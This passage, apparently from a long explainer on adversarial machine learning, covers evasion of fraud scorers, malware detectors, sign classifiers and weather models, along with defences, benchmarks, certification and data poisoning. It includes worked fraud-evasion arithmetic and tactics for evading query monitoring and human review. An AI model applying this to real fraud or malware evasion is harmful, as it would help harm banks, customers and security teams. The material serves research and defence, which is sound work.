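|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The fraudster chooses the amount and the timing | The attacker can add or rewrite code | The attacker can attach printed stickers |
| Preserved function | The money still reaches the fraudster | The malicious code still works | People still recognise the sign |
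| Plausibility | An investigator sees nothing odd | An analyst takes it for a real app | Passers-by take the stickers for graffiti |
| Survival of preprocessing | The change remains after the bank recalculates its features | The change remains after a tool strips out unused code | The pattern remains after the camera has captured and compressed it |

They also prove that an attack on the object can exist only if an attack on the features exists within the same constraints. But a successful change to the features guarantees a successful change to the object only if the attacker also knows transformations that can produce any permitted set of feature values.

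### The fraudster's real options

The fraud scorer blocked the payment (2, 0.5, 1), which is twice the usual size, from a six-month-old account with one new payee. On paper, moving every feature by 0.67 got it through. In reality, waiting for the account to age enough would take two and a half years if nothing else changed, and the only useful change to the payees is from one to zero. With the account age fixed and no new payee, the score becomes

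z = 1.2x₁ − 0.8(0.5) + 1.0(0) − 1.0 = 1.2x₁ − 1.4

Dropping the new payee isn't enough, because a payment of twice the usual size still scores 1.0. The fraudster must also cut the payment to just under 1.17 times the usual size, so that 1.2x₁ is below 1.4.

If the customer's usual payment is £100, the fraudster gets about £116 instead of the intended £200. Since the third feature counts only payees added today, the fraudster can add the payee one day and pay it the next, at the risk that the customer notices in between. Waiting also makes the account a day older, which lowers the score by 0.002. A fraudster who can't wait has to send less than £34 to a payee added that day.

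A distance such as L₂ says little about these choices, because it treats one payee and one multiple of the usual payment as equally large changes. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes threat models based on what an attack costs and what it earns, in place of the requirement that nobody should notice the change. For the fraudster, the problem becomes

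maximise gain(x′) − cost(x → x′) subject to z(x′) < 0

If the stolen login cost £50, the attacker makes £66 from the £116 payment but loses £17 on a £33 payment. The bank can therefore deter some fraud without detecting it, if the payments that get through are worth less than the attack costs. But the calculation has to cover the whole attack. Once the payee is a day old, a £100 payment scores −0.2, so two of them would take the full £200.

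### Loans, network traffic and other tables

Real tabular models have many more features, and the first step is to work out which ones an attacker controls. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on financial risk models, lets a borrower alter the self-reported loan amount, income, purpose and term, but not credit-bureau records or the lender's internal features. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) likewise does not let the attacker change date of birth or account age. Features can also constrain one another. For instance, a loan's monthly instalment depends on its amount, interest rate and term, so an attacker who changes one of these but not the instalment produces an impossible application.

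Researchers can apply such constraints during the attack or after it, and the choice can reverse the result. The shift of 0.67 turned the fraudster's payment into (1.33, 1.17, 0.33). Restoring the account age to 0.5 and rounding the payees to zero gives a score of 0.2, so the bank blocks the payment. A tester who stopped there would report that the constraints had stopped the attack, although a payment of 1.16 times the usual size gets through. *FraudBench* distinguishes a test that discards infeasible results at the end from one that repairs the input after every step and continues the search. It warns that a low count of successes in the first test may reflect an inefficient attack rather than a robust model.

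This distinction may explain why two earlier studies seem to disagree. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) built the constraints into the attack and reported misclassification rates above 95%, and about 50% when the attacker controlled only five randomly chosen features. It concluded that constrained data are as vulnerable as unconstrained data. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) found constrained data naturally more robust. It created adversarial examples first and then moved them to the nearest valid inputs, which restored the model's accuracy by 34% in one experiment. The 2020 paper's higher attack rate is the better guide to what an attacker who knows the constraints can do. *FENCE* (2019), a framework for attacking neural networks whose input features depend on one another, generates feasible examples directly, as the 2020 paper does.

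*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) provides the widest comparison. It uses the *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which has two parts. The first is a version of PGD that penalises broken constraints and projects the input back towards valid values. The second is a genetic algorithm, which scores many candidate inputs on how wrong the model is, how small the change is and how few constraints are broken. It then keeps and recombines the best candidates, so it needs no gradient. The table shows the range across five neural-network designs with ordinary training.

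| Task | Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Accuracy under constrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 66.4–69.5% | 0.0–53.6% |
| Botnet detection | 95.1–97.8% | 0.0–95.3% |
| Phishing links | 92.5–94.4% | 8.9–58.0% |
| Malware detection | 93.0–99.0% | 93.0–97.0% |
| Survival in intensive care | 72.3–79.8% | 5.3–60.9% |

Constraints don't make tabular models safe in general. In credit scoring, one design's accuracy fell from 68.3% to zero under attack, while another, slightly less accurate on ordinary applications, kept 53.6%. On botnet traffic, which has 360 constraints, two designs lost no accuracy and one fell to zero. Comparing their accuracy on ordinary traffic would not show a buyer which one was vulnerable. Simonetto and colleagues also found that, for models with ordinary training, resistance to an attack that ignored the constraints did not predict resistance to one that respected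 them.

Their attacker knows the constraints, but an outsider may not, and a monitoring system can quarantine an application whose numbers are inconsistent. The constraints may not stay secret, though, because *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) provides a procedure for learning them from data. Many studies still leave out feasibility. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) restricts its attacks to features a borrower could change, but acknowledges that FGSM and PGD do not fully represent feasibility, borrowers' incentives or a lender's verification checks.

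Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL learn from large collections of tables in advance. The user then supplies some labelled rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify, and the model classifies them without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, 2025) studied targeted attacks on both models and found that the models also make useful surrogates. Altered rows prepared on them fooled random forests and XGBoost, two common kinds of tree ensemble, and to a lesser extent neural networks for tabular data. This gives attackers another way to attack tree models, which lack the gradients that many attacks use.

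*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with the older XGBoost on 49 classification data sets. The most damaging condition, a distortion of the feature values, lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.756 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.737, a similar loss. These averages don't show how often an attacker would succeed by altering one chosen loan application within its constraints. TabPFN also reads labelled rows as context when it makes a prediction, so an attacker can carry out poisoning at that stage by corrupting those rows. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests three ways of doing this, alongside evasion.

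### Programs that must still run

A malware author can't delete every feature that identifies a program as malicious, because some of them carry out the attack. Attackers usually add things instead, such as data that the program never reads, code that never runs, or calls whose results are never used. Replacing a passage of code with an equivalent one also preserves the program's function. The fourth condition limits all of these methods, since a defender may remove unused data and code before the detector examines the file.

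Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, an Android malware detector that adds up weighted features much as the fraud scorer does. They transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones so that the added code never ran, but automatic analysis couldn't easily detect this. They had measured the features of each piece of code beforehand, including side effects, so they could choose the pieces that lowered the score most. Their dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Excluding apps on which the transplanting software crashed, every malicious app that the detector had caught got past it after being altered. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

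They obtained the same 100% against a hardened version of DREBIN, which spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The extra changes took hardly any more work, because a single transplanted piece brings many features with it. Measuring robustness by the number of changed features therefore overstated the defence's benefit.

The 100% comes from a white-box attacker, and it doesn't mean that every altered app remained harmful. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests. Pierazzi and colleagues relied mainly on their attack's design, which only added code that never ran, and also checked that each app installed and started. *DroidBreaker* (2026) argues that incomplete tests of this kind have given a false impression that the problem of making working adversarial apps is solved.

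Detectors that watch a program's behaviour are harder to fool this way, because code that never runs doesn't appear in what they record. *Tarallo* (2025) attacks such detectors by changing the sequence of calls a program makes to the operating system. The researchers ran each original and altered program five times in an isolated environment and found that 89% of the altered programs kept their function. Some of the remaining differences may have been due to chance, since a program can behave differently from one run to the next.

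Reported success rates for attacks on malware detectors can mislead. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025), a study of Windows malware, reports that function-preserving attacks beat its defended detector 24.9% of the time. But the attacks fooled the detector in 29.3% of cases and 92.4% of the files passed validation, which gives 27.0%. The 24.9% seems to come from applying the pass rate twice. The validation also checked the structure of the file, and a well-formed file may still contain a broken program.

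In *TabularBench*, by contrast, the malware models lost almost nothing under attack. That attack worked on features within an L₂ budget, whereas Pierazzi and colleagues set no limit on the number of features. The detectors and data differed too, so the budget may not be the only reason for the gap. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that some programs may have no evasive version at all. If D is the detector, with 1 meaning malware, and V(m) is the set of all variants of program m that keep its function, then evasion is impossible when

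D(m′) = 1 for every m′ in V(m)

This proves that even the best possible search can fail, but it doesn't show how often real detectors make such a search fail. A failed search doesn't establish that the condition holds, because nobody can list every variant.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) observes that, without a usable gradient, most attackers on real program files work by trial and error, using the detector's outputs. *REPLICANT* (2026) reduces the effort per program. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own attempts, to develop a general strategy for choosing harmless pieces of code, rather than solving a new optimisation problem for each file.

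### Spectacle frames and road signs

A physical attack has to work after it has been printed and then captured by a camera. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that made face-recognition models misidentify the wearer. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the method used only printable colours and smooth transitions, so that the frames looked legitimate, and it allowed for head movements. The attack failed under some changes in lighting or distance from the camera.

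Road signs became the standard target soon afterwards. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues misled sign classifiers with black-and-white stickers. The general method is to find one pattern that works on average across many viewing conditions:

maximise E[L(v(x + δ), y)]

where v stands for a random change of distance, angle or light. A pattern that has to work under all of them needs to be bolder, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks typically require much larger changes than digital ones. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) then claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system.

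A broader test gave a much less alarming result. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera. They prepared each attack on two surrogate models and drove four recent car models from popular US brands past the altered signs. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, which made 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination three times. The attacks succeeded every time in two combinations and failed every time in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when the attacks were transferred to other models.

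Both successes involved stop signs and the same car. The attack with the highest laboratory transfer rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, reliably fooled one. Laboratory transfer rates were therefore a poor guide to which attack would work on which product.

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that much of the gap comes from what they call spatial memorization. Three of the four cars remembered a sign that they had seen for one second, even after the researchers had hidden it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment on the approach. To make the car see a sign that isn't there, it has to work only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and the attack works with probability f in each:

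hiding succeeds with probability fᵐ

a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With f = 0.5 and five stretches, the results are 3% and 97%. The researchers applied a version of this calculation to white-box attacks on laboratory models. One attack hid the sign in 56.8% of video frames, but they calculated that it would hide the sign from a car with such a memory only 6.6% of the time. The attack was weakest between five and ten metres from the sign, where it worked in only 10% of frames. The formula treats the stretches as independent. If an attack that works in one stretch tends to work in the next, hiding would succeed more often than the formula predicts.

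Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not memorise stop signs resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the car fooled by two of them did memorise. The manufacturers' models may differ too much from the surrogates. The low test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, where a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. At 30 mph it takes just over two seconds, which leaves far fewer chances to detect the sign. The researchers did not test false signs on the real cars, although they calculated that these are the greater danger.

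### Weather observations

Tiny changes can have large effects when a model has millions of inputs, as in weather forecasting. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's GenCast, which predicts the weather from two recent states of the atmosphere on a global grid. Each state holds more than five million values at the resolution they used. The attacker controls one of roughly a hundred meteorological satellites and tries to make the forecast for a chosen place two days ahead show or hide extreme weather.

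GenCast starts each prediction from random noise and cleans it up in 40 steps, the technique behind many image generators. Calculating a gradient through all 40 steps would take too much computation, so Imgrund and colleagues approximated them with two. They then adjusted the input 50 times, as in PGD. After each adjustment, they projected the change so that, for every variable, it averaged zero over the globe and its spread stayed within 0.25% of the normal error in the data. They describe the attack as altering 0.1% of the measurements, but this limit applies to the size of the added noise, not the number of values that change.

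The experiments covered 100 large population centres on random dates in 2022. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough to make the model forecast extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full budget, the attack raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second, the temperature by 24.6°C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 mm. In a reconstruction of Hurricane Katrina, the attack moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans.

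The need to look plausible hardly limited the attacker. A statistical test detected only about 3% of the attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain, even though the hypothetical defender running it knew the natural error exactly, which no real forecaster does.

It is unclear whether the attack would survive preprocessing. Before a model such as GenCast runs, forecasters merge readings from satellites, balloons, ships and land stations with the previous forecast, in a step called data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues altered the grid after this step, whereas an attacker with one satellite could alter only some of the readings that go into it. They kept the change well below an average satellite's estimated influence, so its size is believable. But this doesn't show that the attacker could produce the exact pattern, because assimilation might blur it or add side effects.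 Newer systems that learn assimilation and forecasting together could remove this obstacle by giving the attacker a gradient back to the raw readings.

The attacker also has to keep up the deception as new forecasts replace old ones, and needs a copy of the model. A copy of GenCast is currently easy to get because its weights are public. Against a secret model that runs once every 12 hours, 1,000 queries would take about 500 days.

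## Can a model be made to resist altered inputs?

The constraints on payments, programs and road signs limit the attacker, but they leave the model as fragile as before. Developers can also try to make the model itself more resistant. The main method is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed alongside FGSM. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each altered input. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

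minimise over w: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w, x + δ, y)]

where w stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training examples. The inner part is the attacker's problem, to find the change that raises the loss most. The outer part is the developer's, to choose weights that keep even this worst loss small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer runs a few steps of PGD, updates the weights on the result and repeats.

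For the fraud scorer, the inner problem can be solved exactly. With a budget of 0.2 per feature, the worst change turns the fraudulent payment (2, 0.5, 1) into (1.8, 0.7, 0.8). This lowers the score from 2.0 to 1.4 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.22. The attacker can always lower the score by the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.2 × 3.0 = 0.6, so adversarial training favours small weights.

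Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the model can no longer rely as heavily on the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. It also takes longer than ordinary training. With seven-step PGD, each update needs seven gradients for the inputs and one for the weights, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

### Defences that hid the gradient

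Researchers have proposed many defences that need less computation, but most of those that other researchers examined closely have failed. Often the defence made it harder to calculate which changes to an input would cause an error, but did not reduce the number of such changes.

A bank could do this by rounding every feature to the nearest half before scoring a payment. The slopes are then zero, as they were for the tree model, so a tester who relies on PGD will find no successful attack. But an attacker can ignore the rounding when calculating the slopes and put it back when checking the result. Shifting every feature by 0.76 against its weight gives (1.24, 1.26, 0.24), which rounds to (1, 1.5, 0) and scores −1.0, so the payment gets through. The rounding has only raised the shift the fraudster needs from 0.67 to just over 0.75.

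Anish Athalye and colleagues used this substitution, which they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), to defeat several published defences. Random noise can also hide a gradient, but an attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

Some developers left the model alone and added a detector to reject suspicious inputs. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. A detector produces a score too, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the search:

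minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ) + d · h(x + δ)

where h is positive while the detector would reject the input, and c and d are weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a model that resists them. Florian Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen published defences, even though some of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

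These failures have a common cause. Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, so a designer who adjusts a defence until the known attacks stop working can raise the measurement without making the model more robust. To close the gap, a credible evaluation needs adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence by someone who has studied how it works.

### A standard test

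Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two testers may produce attacks of very different strength. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of automated robustness testing, lists the four:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-DLR does the same with a ratio of raw class scores, so it still has a useful slope when the model is very confident.
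- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it.

AutoAttack counts an image towards robust accuracy only if all four of its attacks fail on that image. In a small demonstration on 50 images in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a model had 58% accuracy under a simple PGD attack and 52% under a short run of the two APGD attacks. *RobustBench* also reports that, in a large-scale study, AutoAttack gave lower robustness figures than the original publications for almost all the defences.

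RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. A fixed test can't adapt to every defence, so the organisers limit which defences they accept. In general, a model must have non-zero gradients and must not use randomness or run an optimisation loop when it classifies. The organisers also accept results from adaptive attacks and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has measured for it.

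MeanSparse shows why both kinds of test are needed. This technique modifies a network that has already had adversarial training. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, the original network had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and AutoAttack put the modified version at 75.28%, apparently a new record. An adaptive attack using BPDA then reduced the modified version to 73.10%, slightly below the original. The same thing happened with a second CIFAR-10 network, which went from 71.07% to 72.08% and then to 68.94%, and with a network on the leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes.

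### What the best models achieve

The table compares accuracy on ordinary images with accuracy under attack. The CIFAR-10 rows show the leaderboard as of 2 April 2026. The ImageNet row comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July study of the 186 resistant models that RobustBench lists. Each budget is the most an attack may change any pixel value (an L∞ limit).

| Model | Budget | Ordinary images | Under attack |
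|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best entry | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, best entry | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best entry | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Adversarial training works, raising accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from zero to nearly three-quarters, but the best entry still misclassifies about one attacked image in four. The ImageNet figure may be too high, because that model uses MeanSparse and was tested only with AutoAttack.

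The best resistant model on the leaderboard correctly classifies 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, while Bunzel found that the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%. The resistant model therefore makes about 6.3 errors per hundred ordinary images, compared with 0.5. The leaderboard's undefended model scores 94.78%, but it is a much smaller network than the resistant one, so comparing those two understates the loss of accuracy.

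Comparing models of exactly the same design gives a fairer estimate. On average, the resistant versions were 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include old and weak defences, and Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracy from published sources that used different training recipes. Still, the ten most resistant models on ImageNet were on average 13.1 points less accurate than the best ordinary model of any design.

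Much of the recent progress has come from more data and more computing power. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a mix of CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images. When trained on the photographs alone, one network correctly classified 77.2% of ordinary images and 56.9% of images altered by a 40-step PGD attack. With nine generated images added for every photograph, those figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. The added data improved both kinds of accuracy, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed.

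Longer training helped too, but with diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues trained a larger network for 2,000 passes and measured 72.17% accuracy under AutoAttack. Five times as much training raised this to 74.97%, with 95.76% accuracy on ordinary images. Both figures beat the best leaderboard entry, but they come from the team's own tests, and the leaderboard did not list the model in April 2026. If every further fivefold increase added the same 2.8 points, reaching 90% would take more than 5,000 times as much training. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two measurements.

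Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the best CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard, studied the gap more systematically in 2024. They fitted curves relating robust accuracy to model size, data and computing, and predicted that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%. They estimated that people would do about as well, because some changes within the budget alter an image so much that it no longer clearly shows the original object. Part of the gap is therefore due to the test, and the rest is due to weaknesses in the models.

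On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for a model with one billion parameters trained on a data set of one billion images. This is well above the 62.12% in the table, though few organisations could afford the training.

### Proofs instead of attacks

An attack can show that a model fails, but a failed attack doesn't show that the model is safe. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee that holds against every attack within a stated distance. The system makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the class that the model gives most often. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer stays the same for any change with an L₂ distance below

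R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here p₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p₂ is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64

The fraud scorer shows where the formula comes from. Noise of 0.5 in each feature gives the score a standard deviation of 0.88. The payment (2, 0.5, 1) scores 2.0, which is 2.28 standard deviations above the boundary, so the bank would block 98.9% of the noisy copies. The formula gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.28 = 1.14, which exactly matches the L₂ distance to the boundary found earlier because this boundary is flat. Cohen and colleagues proved that a flat boundary is the worst case, so any other model with the same probabilities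 is at least as hard to fool.

The certificate guarantees only that the model's answer won't change, so an image of a dog misclassified as a cat can also have one. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or other distances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes all of them equally reaches an L₂ distance of 0.64 with a shift of only about 3/255 per value, well below the standard L∞ budget of 8/255.

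The system also has to estimate p₁ from a limited number of copies. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same class, a tester who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of error can claim only that p₁ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to 1.23. More noise allows larger radii but makes the input harder to recognise. According to Vassilev and colleagues, smoothing typically certifies only some test inputs. Combining an ordinary high-accuracy classifier with a model that removes noise has made the method more practical.

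Formal verification gives a guarantee without random sampling by working out every output a model could produce within the budget. For the fraud scorer, this takes one line of arithmetic. If no feature moves by more than 0.5, the fraudulent payment's score can't fall below 2.0 − 3.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the bank blocks every altered version of it.

In a neural network, the program carries these ranges through many layers, and they tend to become too wide. For example, if a lies between −1 and 1, a simple range calculation puts a − a between −2 and 2, although the answer is always zero. More exact methods avoid this but take much longer. Reluplex, an early verifier, checks small networks with a general-purpose logic solver. Later programs handle larger networks, but Vassilev and colleagues still list scale, the amount of computation needed and the limited set of supported operations as obstacles.

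One verified network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly, which would rule it out for most uses.

### Does resistance to tiny changes matter for security?

Most of these results concern changes too small for a person to notice, and researchers disagree about how much the results matter for security. The best argument against them is that real attackers seldom have to keep their changes that small. A fraudster whose payment was blocked can make the next one look quite different, as long as the money arrives. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector was unsure about and identified 100 as adversarial.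 The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because the sample would have excluded any optimised attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

Training against one kind of change can also leave a model exposed to others. Croce and colleagues found that three resistant CIFAR-10 models scored between 22.0% and 38.8% on images with heavy artificial fog, while an ordinary model scored 74.4%. But adversarial training did help on average across many kinds of distortion. *Auto-ART* cites a comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing.

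On the other side, the best argument is that small changes make a clean test. Anyone can check whether an altered image is within the budget and whether the model got it wrong, and this is how researchers were able to expose so many failed defences. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that progress had been slow even on this simple problem. They warned that the problems researchers now study in large language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. If developers can't protect a model against a change with a one-line definition, there is little reason to trust a claim that it resists vaguer ones. Some of the protection also carries over. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, models trained only against L∞ changes improved on the previous best results for L₂ and L₁ changes by about 14% and 13%. (L₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes.)

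Both arguments have merit, but for different systems. Resistance to small changes is a reasonable minimum for a model that reads images. For a model that assesses payments or programs, tests using changes an attacker could feasibly make are a better guide.

Researchers' incentives may also partly explain the slow progress. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. He argues that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt. But much of the imbalance in citations comes from one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and only five defence papers. Without it, the ratio of attack to defence papers, before removing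 duplicates, falls from 1.40 to 1.10. Zhang also acknowledges that citations in reviews don't measure the field's whole output.

The higher standard for defences is partly justified, because a real attacker needs only one method that works. But attack papers should be held to the same rigour, because in the road-sign experiments, attacks with high laboratory success rates mostly failed on real cars. Zhang partly accepts the objection that the shortage is in turning existing defences into working protection. Companies may also use defences they never publish.

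### Measures outside the model

An organisation can make attacks harder without changing the model, most simply by returning less detail. The fraudster recovered the scorer's weights from four exact probabilities, so the bank could round them to two decimal places. Raising the payment size by 0.1 then changes the rounded probability from 0.88 to 0.89, which gives an estimated weight of 0.98 instead of 1.2. But raising it by a full unit changes the rounded probability from 0.88 to 0.96, which gives 1.19. Returning only "allowed" or "blocked" prevents this calculation and forces the attacker to use decision-based attacks, which need more queries.

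The more queries an attack makes, the more likely the organisation is to notice it. Attacks such as HopSkipJump send batches of almost identical inputs, which few ordinary customers do. A monitoring system can compare each query with recent ones and slow down or block an account that sends too many similar inputs. Attackers can respond by spreading their queries over many accounts or several weeks. If the bank blocks an account after 20 suspicious payments, an attack that needs 1,000 queries requires 50 accounts. Monitoring makes query-based attacks harder, but it does little against a transfer attack, in which the target may receive only the finished input. The same measures can hinder someone who wants to copy the model.

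An independent check helps most when it relies on information the attacker can't alter. A bank can telephone the customer about a payment to a new payee, and a lender can compare an applicant's stated income with payroll records. The attacker then has to deceive the customer or forge the records as well. A second model that uses the same features is a weaker check. If two models each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are unrelated, but 10% do when they always miss the same attacks. Attacks tend to transfer between models, so unrelated errors are unlikely, and an attacker who knows about both models can search for an input that fools both.

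Human reviewers can notice details that a model misses, such as a blurred logo on a phishing page. But most organisations can review only the cases that the model marks as uncertain. An attacker can avoid review by moving the input well past the decision boundary, so that the model gives its wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker can also overwhelm the reviewers. If a team can examine 100 payments a day and an attacker submits 900 doubtful ones on top of the usual 100, it can examine only one in ten.

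## How can training data be used to corrupt a model?

The defences described so far assume that the developer trained the model on sound data. Poisoning attacks break that assumption.

One mislabelled example can have a large effect. Suppose the payment (2, 0.5, 1) was fraud but enters the fraud scorer's training data labelled as honest. The error p − y is then 0.88 instead of −0.12, so the example changes the weights about seven times as much. A single training step, again one tenth of the slope, lowers the payment's score from 2.0 to 1.45. The bank would then have to train on six correctly labelled copies of the payment to bring the score back above 2.0.

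An attacker can use this influence to make the model worse for everyone, to change its answers for one case or group, or to plant a backdoor. The choice affects how much data the attacker needs and how easily the owner will notice.

### Making the whole model worse

The most damaging poison is the solution to a two-level optimisation problem:

maximise over D′: L(D_val, w*)

subject to w* = the weights w that minimise L(D ∪ D′, w)

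Here D is the clean training data, D′ is the poison, and D_val is a set of ordinary examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The lower level is the victim's training, and the upper level is the attacker's choice of poison. The model's weights are fixed in an evasion attack, but in poisoning they change whenever the attacker changes the poison, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the model after every adjustment.

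Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how an attacker can calculate a harmful training point for a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places its boundary to leave the widest possible margin between two classes. The boundary shifts smoothly when one training point moves slightly, so the attacker can calculate how the trained model will respond. To attack a model that classified handwritten digits, they copied an image of a 7, labelled it as a 1, and changed its pixels step by step in the direction that raised the error most, updating the SVM after each step. In the runs they showed, adding one such image to 100 training images raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues describe as generally unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

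Retraining a neural network after every change to the poisoned data would take an attacker far too long. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes back-gradient descent, which approximates the best changes without fully training the network each time. Poisoning also works on forecasting models. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker could not add records but could alter the recorded outcomes of real ones by at most 3% of their overall size. This more than doubled the error of a regression model trained on 100 records.

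Label flipping is simpler because the attacker only changes the labels of existing examples and needs no knowledge of the model, but it usually requires poisoning more of the data. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels lowered a logistic model's accuracy on handwritten digits by about seven percentage points but barely changed a random forest's. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* reports a similar pattern for network intrusion detection. With 10% of the labelled rows flipped, TabPFN and TabICL both remained more than 99% accurate. With 20% flipped, TabPFN was still 98.9% accurate, but TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2% on average and varied widely between trials.

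Some data sets resist poisoning much better than others, so the share of poisoned data is a poor predictor of the damage. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best published attacks on undefended linear SVMs, adding 3% poison each time. The error rate rose by less than four percentage points for telling 6s from 9s, by about nine for photographs of dogs and fish, and by more than 30 for the Enron email data set.

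Suya and colleagues proved, for simplified bell-shaped data, that a model is safer from poisoning when its classes lie far apart and vary little, and when the attacker has little freedom in placing the poison. A model with low error on clean data can still be vulnerable. When they removed the emails closest to the decision boundary, which made the Enron task easier, poison still raised the error by more than 30 points.

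### A detector that keeps learning

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags anything too far from them. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector whose centre c is the mean of its training points. It accepts a new point x if

‖x − c‖ ≤ r

Every accepted point is added to the training data and moves the centre slightly. The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful point that lies outside the radius. The attacker can send new points but cannot alter old ones.

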